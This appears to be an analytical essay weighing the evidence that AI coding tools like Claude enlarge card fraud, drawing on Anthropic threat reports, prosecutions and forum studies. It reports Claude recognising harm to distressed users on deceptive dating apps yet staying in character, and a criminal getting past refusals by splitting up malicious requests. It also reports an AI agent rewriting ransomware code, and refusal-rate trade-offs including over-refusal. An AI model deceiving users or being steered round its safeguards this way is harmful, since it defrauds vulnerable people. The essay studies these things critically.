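Anthropic says that software like the carding store's would typically take a team of skilled developers to build, and that it could make card fraud larger and more effective. Its August 2025 report gives no evidence for either claim. Prosecutors, academics, security companies and Anthropic have published material relevant to both, but most of it concerns other criminals.

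### Card checking before AI coding agents

Criminals checked stolen cards on a large scale long before Claude Code existed. Try2Check, which US authorities shut down in May 2023, is a well-documented example. Prosecutors allege in *Cybercriminal Network Fueling the Global Stolen Credit Card Trade is Dismantled* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York) that Denis Kulkov, who lives in Russia, created the service in 2005 and earned at least $18 million in bitcoin from it. They also allege that it performed at least 16 million checks in nine months of 2018, and at least 17 million in the 13 months from September 2021.

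Anthropic gives no comparable number for the carding store, which may have checked more cards than Try2Check or far fewer. The prosecutors' figures suggest that a checker could process millions of cards a year without AI coding tools.

Stores also worked closely with checkers before AI could write the code. Many gave refunds for dead cards if a trusted checker confirmed the customer's complaint, according to Krebs on Security (2023). The bigger stores steered customers towards their own-brand versions of Try2Check, mainly to reduce such disputes. Intel 471 shows one checker that offers an API, so a store's software can send it cards directly. Intel 471 also judges that stores with built-in checkers already let unsophisticated criminals commit card fraud quickly, and its assessment does not mention AI.

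This history weakens the claim about a team of developers. The carding store's owner only had to connect the store to three existing checkers. Building a checker would have meant finding merchants or payment systems to abuse. Switching between the checkers took extra work, but the closure of Try2Check had already given stores a reason to want a backup.

The number of people who ran Try2Check itself is less clear. The indictment charges only Kulkov, but the State Department also offered $1 million for information identifying "other key leaders in the group", according to a Reuters story in the Daily Maverick. Those leaders may have handled money or customers rather than software.

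### The frkoo carding shop

The closest later parallel to the carding store is a shop in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Its owner, a French speaker who used the name "frkoo", was a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands payment not to publish it. The shop sold stolen card records with information about each card, the cardholder's personal details and a map of victims' addresses. Customers reached it through Telegram. Its web address imitated that of the French national police, and Anthropic believes this was branding rather than a trap for victims.

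The platform behind the shop also let users search data from several French breaches. One set held about 400,000 records from a telecoms or internet company, including bank account numbers. Separately, frkoo ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. This system and a similar one for code-sharing accounts provided the initial access in most of the confirmed break-ins Anthropic links to frkoo.

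That is a lot of software for one person to run, which fits the idea that AI can replace a team. But Anthropic does not say which parts Claude wrote, how long they took or what frkoo could have built alone. It says that frkoo "continued" developing the shop on a stolen AI key, so some of it may be older than that access. The software also carelessly exposed the address of one of frkoo's own servers and the password to another system.

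In the 2026 report, Anthropic broadens the claim about teams, saying that individual criminals now run campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. As evidence it cites the speed of attacks, including one break-in that went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. It does not compare this speed with that of attackers who worked without AI, and breaking into a company requires different skills from running a card shop.

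Unlike the 2025 fraud cases, another ShinyHunters break-in included the theft of card details. The attackers took millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from a technology provider. They put the data on a public website to press the company for a ransom. Anthropic does not specify what Claude did in this break-in or whether anyone sold the cards through frkoo's shop.

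### Identity checks and dating apps

Anthropic also gives more detail about identity fraud in 2026 than it did about the synthetic identity service. The Russian-speaking criminal it calls GTG-50020, who automated ways past identity checks, used bots to open accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. The criminal used commercial services to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and stored the verified accounts for later use.

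The same criminal sent victims to a fake verification page to intercept their identity checks. The page passed their answers to the real one, then captured their documents and logged-in session.

In interception, the person who passes the check is real, so it is not synthetic identity fraud, and a company that looks for invented applicants would find nothing wrong. The bots may have used invented people, but Anthropic does not say whose details they entered. It also does not say how many accounts or victims were involved, or how much of either method depended on AI.

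The 2026 report gives much better figures for its only separate scam case. A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. It advertised the service as fully human, and users paid for coins to keep chatting. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that talked to at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

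The studio mixed in roughly one real person for every three AI personas. The real people made the video calls that Claude could not, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation showed how the business made its money. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who were seriously ill or in distress, but stayed in character.

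Anthropic calls the operation a "cousin" of the 2025 romance scam bot, but that bot wrote messages for human scammers to send, whereas Claude held these conversations itself. Without AI, the studio would have needed a large staff to do the same. The operation is therefore much stronger evidence than the carding store that AI can increase the scale of a fraud, though Anthropic does not estimate how much money users lost.

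Card fraud may not grow in the same way, because it does not depend on long conversations. Anthropic argues that AI cuts the labour needed for each attack but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, so less valuable targets become worth attacking. A card shop's owner could also save labour on programming, but would still have to obtain stolen cards and get past banks' defences.

### What criminals write about AI

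Academic studies of crime forums do not depend on an AI company's choice of cases. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 forum threads that contained AI-related terms and were started between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. They found that AI coding tools mostly saved time for people who could already program, and were less useful to beginners than the ready-made scripts that criminals already shared.

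Hughes and colleagues' findings changed somewhat when they added threads up to July 2026. From January, forum users began using Claude widely for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing. They mostly used it for the ordinary software behind an illegal business, and beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Others announced projects they had finished with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from them.

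The carding store came before the surge but fits this pattern, because its new functions were ordinary web programming and its owner was apparently already skilled.

But a study of open forums could easily miss this store, because it was invite-only and its owner had little reason to explain the software in public. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see closed groups, but argue that if AI were making a major difference, criminals would be selling tools or sharing guides based on it. That is a good argument about software that criminals sell to one another, but a weaker one about software that a store's owner keeps private.

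*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examined 163 forum conversations from January to July 2025, just before Anthropic published the carding case. The data came from the security company Flare, whose collection includes forums that vet new members, such as XSS, where the creator of the stealer-log profiler demonstrated it. The researchers found that criminals were increasingly curious about AI but had doubts about whether it worked and whether it was safe for them to use.

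AI adoption was concentrated in fraud, scams and manipulation, according to Help Net Security's article on the study, *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Many people tested ordinary AI tools to draft messages and refine scripts, while a smaller group experimented with automation. The romance scam bot was therefore probably closer to common practice in 2025 than the carding store was.

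*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on carding forums. The researchers searched nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 AI-related terms, including Claude. The terms appeared in 0.30% of posts and comments overall, but in only 0.09% of those in the two communities for stolen card data. The hacking community had the highest share, at 1.04%.

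These percentages understate recent interest because the data go back to 2018, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Even after that release, only 29 of about 7,000 posts in the card communities mentioned AI. Those posts attracted a median of eight comments, compared with four for the others, which Sundriyal and colleagues interpret as a response to novelty.

Counting mentions is a poor way to measure use, because someone who maintains a card shop with Claude Code has no need to discuss it on a carding forum. The Dread data also stop in January 2026, when Hughes and colleagues saw widespread adoption of Claude begin.

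A ransomware case from 2026 suggests that AI may be reducing the skill needed for cybercrime more than the forums indicate. During the attack, known as JadePuffer, an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the security company that uncovered the attack, said that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. But an analyst at another company pointed out that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom. If so, the attacker could not have collected any money, and a skilled criminal would probably have noticed the error.

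### How often Claude refuses

Claude could do little to increase card fraud if it reliably refused criminal coding requests. Anthropic tests its models for this, but the results vary by model and setting. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious requests in one coding test but did worse in another that used Claude Code, according to the press report *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*.

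*Claude Code*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports that in a Claude Code setting, two later models, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.72% and 80.94% of malicious requests respectively. Mythos Preview also completed fewer harmless or dual-use tasks, 92.75% compared with 97.47% for Sonnet 4.6. The models ran under slightly different instructions, so the comparison is not exact. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off for Sonnet 5, which refuses malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more requests that it should accept.

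Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude's own website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, than through the API without them. A criminal with a stolen API key can send requests without those instructions.

None of these figures is specific to card fraud, and the carding store would be a difficult case for any such test because its code looks ordinary. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the user who sometimes got past its safeguards by splitting up the work. A high refusal rate in a test may therefore mean only that criminals have to hide their purpose.

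### Effects on card fraud

Security companies can sometimes follow a stolen card without access to anyone's AI account. Recorded Future's *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack* describes one that appeared on 28 September 2025 at a merchant abused by a card-testing service. Another test followed on 10 October and two more on 21 October, probably because the card had changed hands. The next day, someone tried to use it to spend about $200 on Anthropic's platform, and Anthropic blocked the payment.

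In this case, card fraud was a way to get access to AI. The attempt coincided with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November, but Recorded Future says it cannot definitively link the two, despite the title of its report. This case involved one card, but Anthropic says that services reselling access to Claude create thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen cards.

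The dates also suggest that better software might not speed up card fraud very much. The card passed its first test 24 days before the attempted purchase, and Recorded Future thinks criminals let it "age" and then resold it during that time. Faster checking would have shortened that delay only slightly. A single card may not be typical, though, and software could still help a store handle more cards at once.

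Loss figures for card fraud do not separate out AI's contribution. The nearest official measure comes from the FBI, which received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million, according to Sundriyal and colleagues. These complaints cover many kinds of fraud and probably depend on victims noticing that AI was involved. Someone may recognise a cloned voice or a fake video, but a cardholder cannot know whether Claude Code helped maintain the shop that sold their card. AI could therefore have a substantial effect on carding without it showing up in these complaints.

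### Criticism of Anthropic's reports

Much of the evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, and some critics regard its disclosures as marketing, though they were mainly responding to the November 2025 espionage report. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that the November report advertised the strength of Anthropic's technology and improved its reputation for openness. Jones also noted complaints that the November report was vague, but mentioned the August report only in passing.

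Another criticism was that the espionage report lacked technical traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. A reader relayed this complaint in the comments on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), a blog post about the report, but questioned how much such traces would have helped, since the attackers had relied mostly on publicly available tools.

Academics disagree about how much weight such reports deserve. Hughes and colleagues point out that AI and security companies generally do not publish the data behind their reports, and that the security industry has an incentive to present small experiments as major trends. Dupont and colleagues are also wary of industry hype, but they describe Anthropic's analysis of the espionage campaign as "more rigorous" than a report that attributed 80% of ransomware to AI.

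The complaint about missing evidence applies even more strongly to the four fraud cases of August 2025, for which Anthropic published no indicators. For its 2026 cases, it listed web domains, a network address and app names for the dating apps, and network addresses and Telegram groups for the ShinyHunters affiliates. Banks, app stores and other investigators can compare these indicators with their own records. A match could confirm that an operation existed and help find more of its victims, but it would not show what Claude wrote or how well the criminals could have managed without it.
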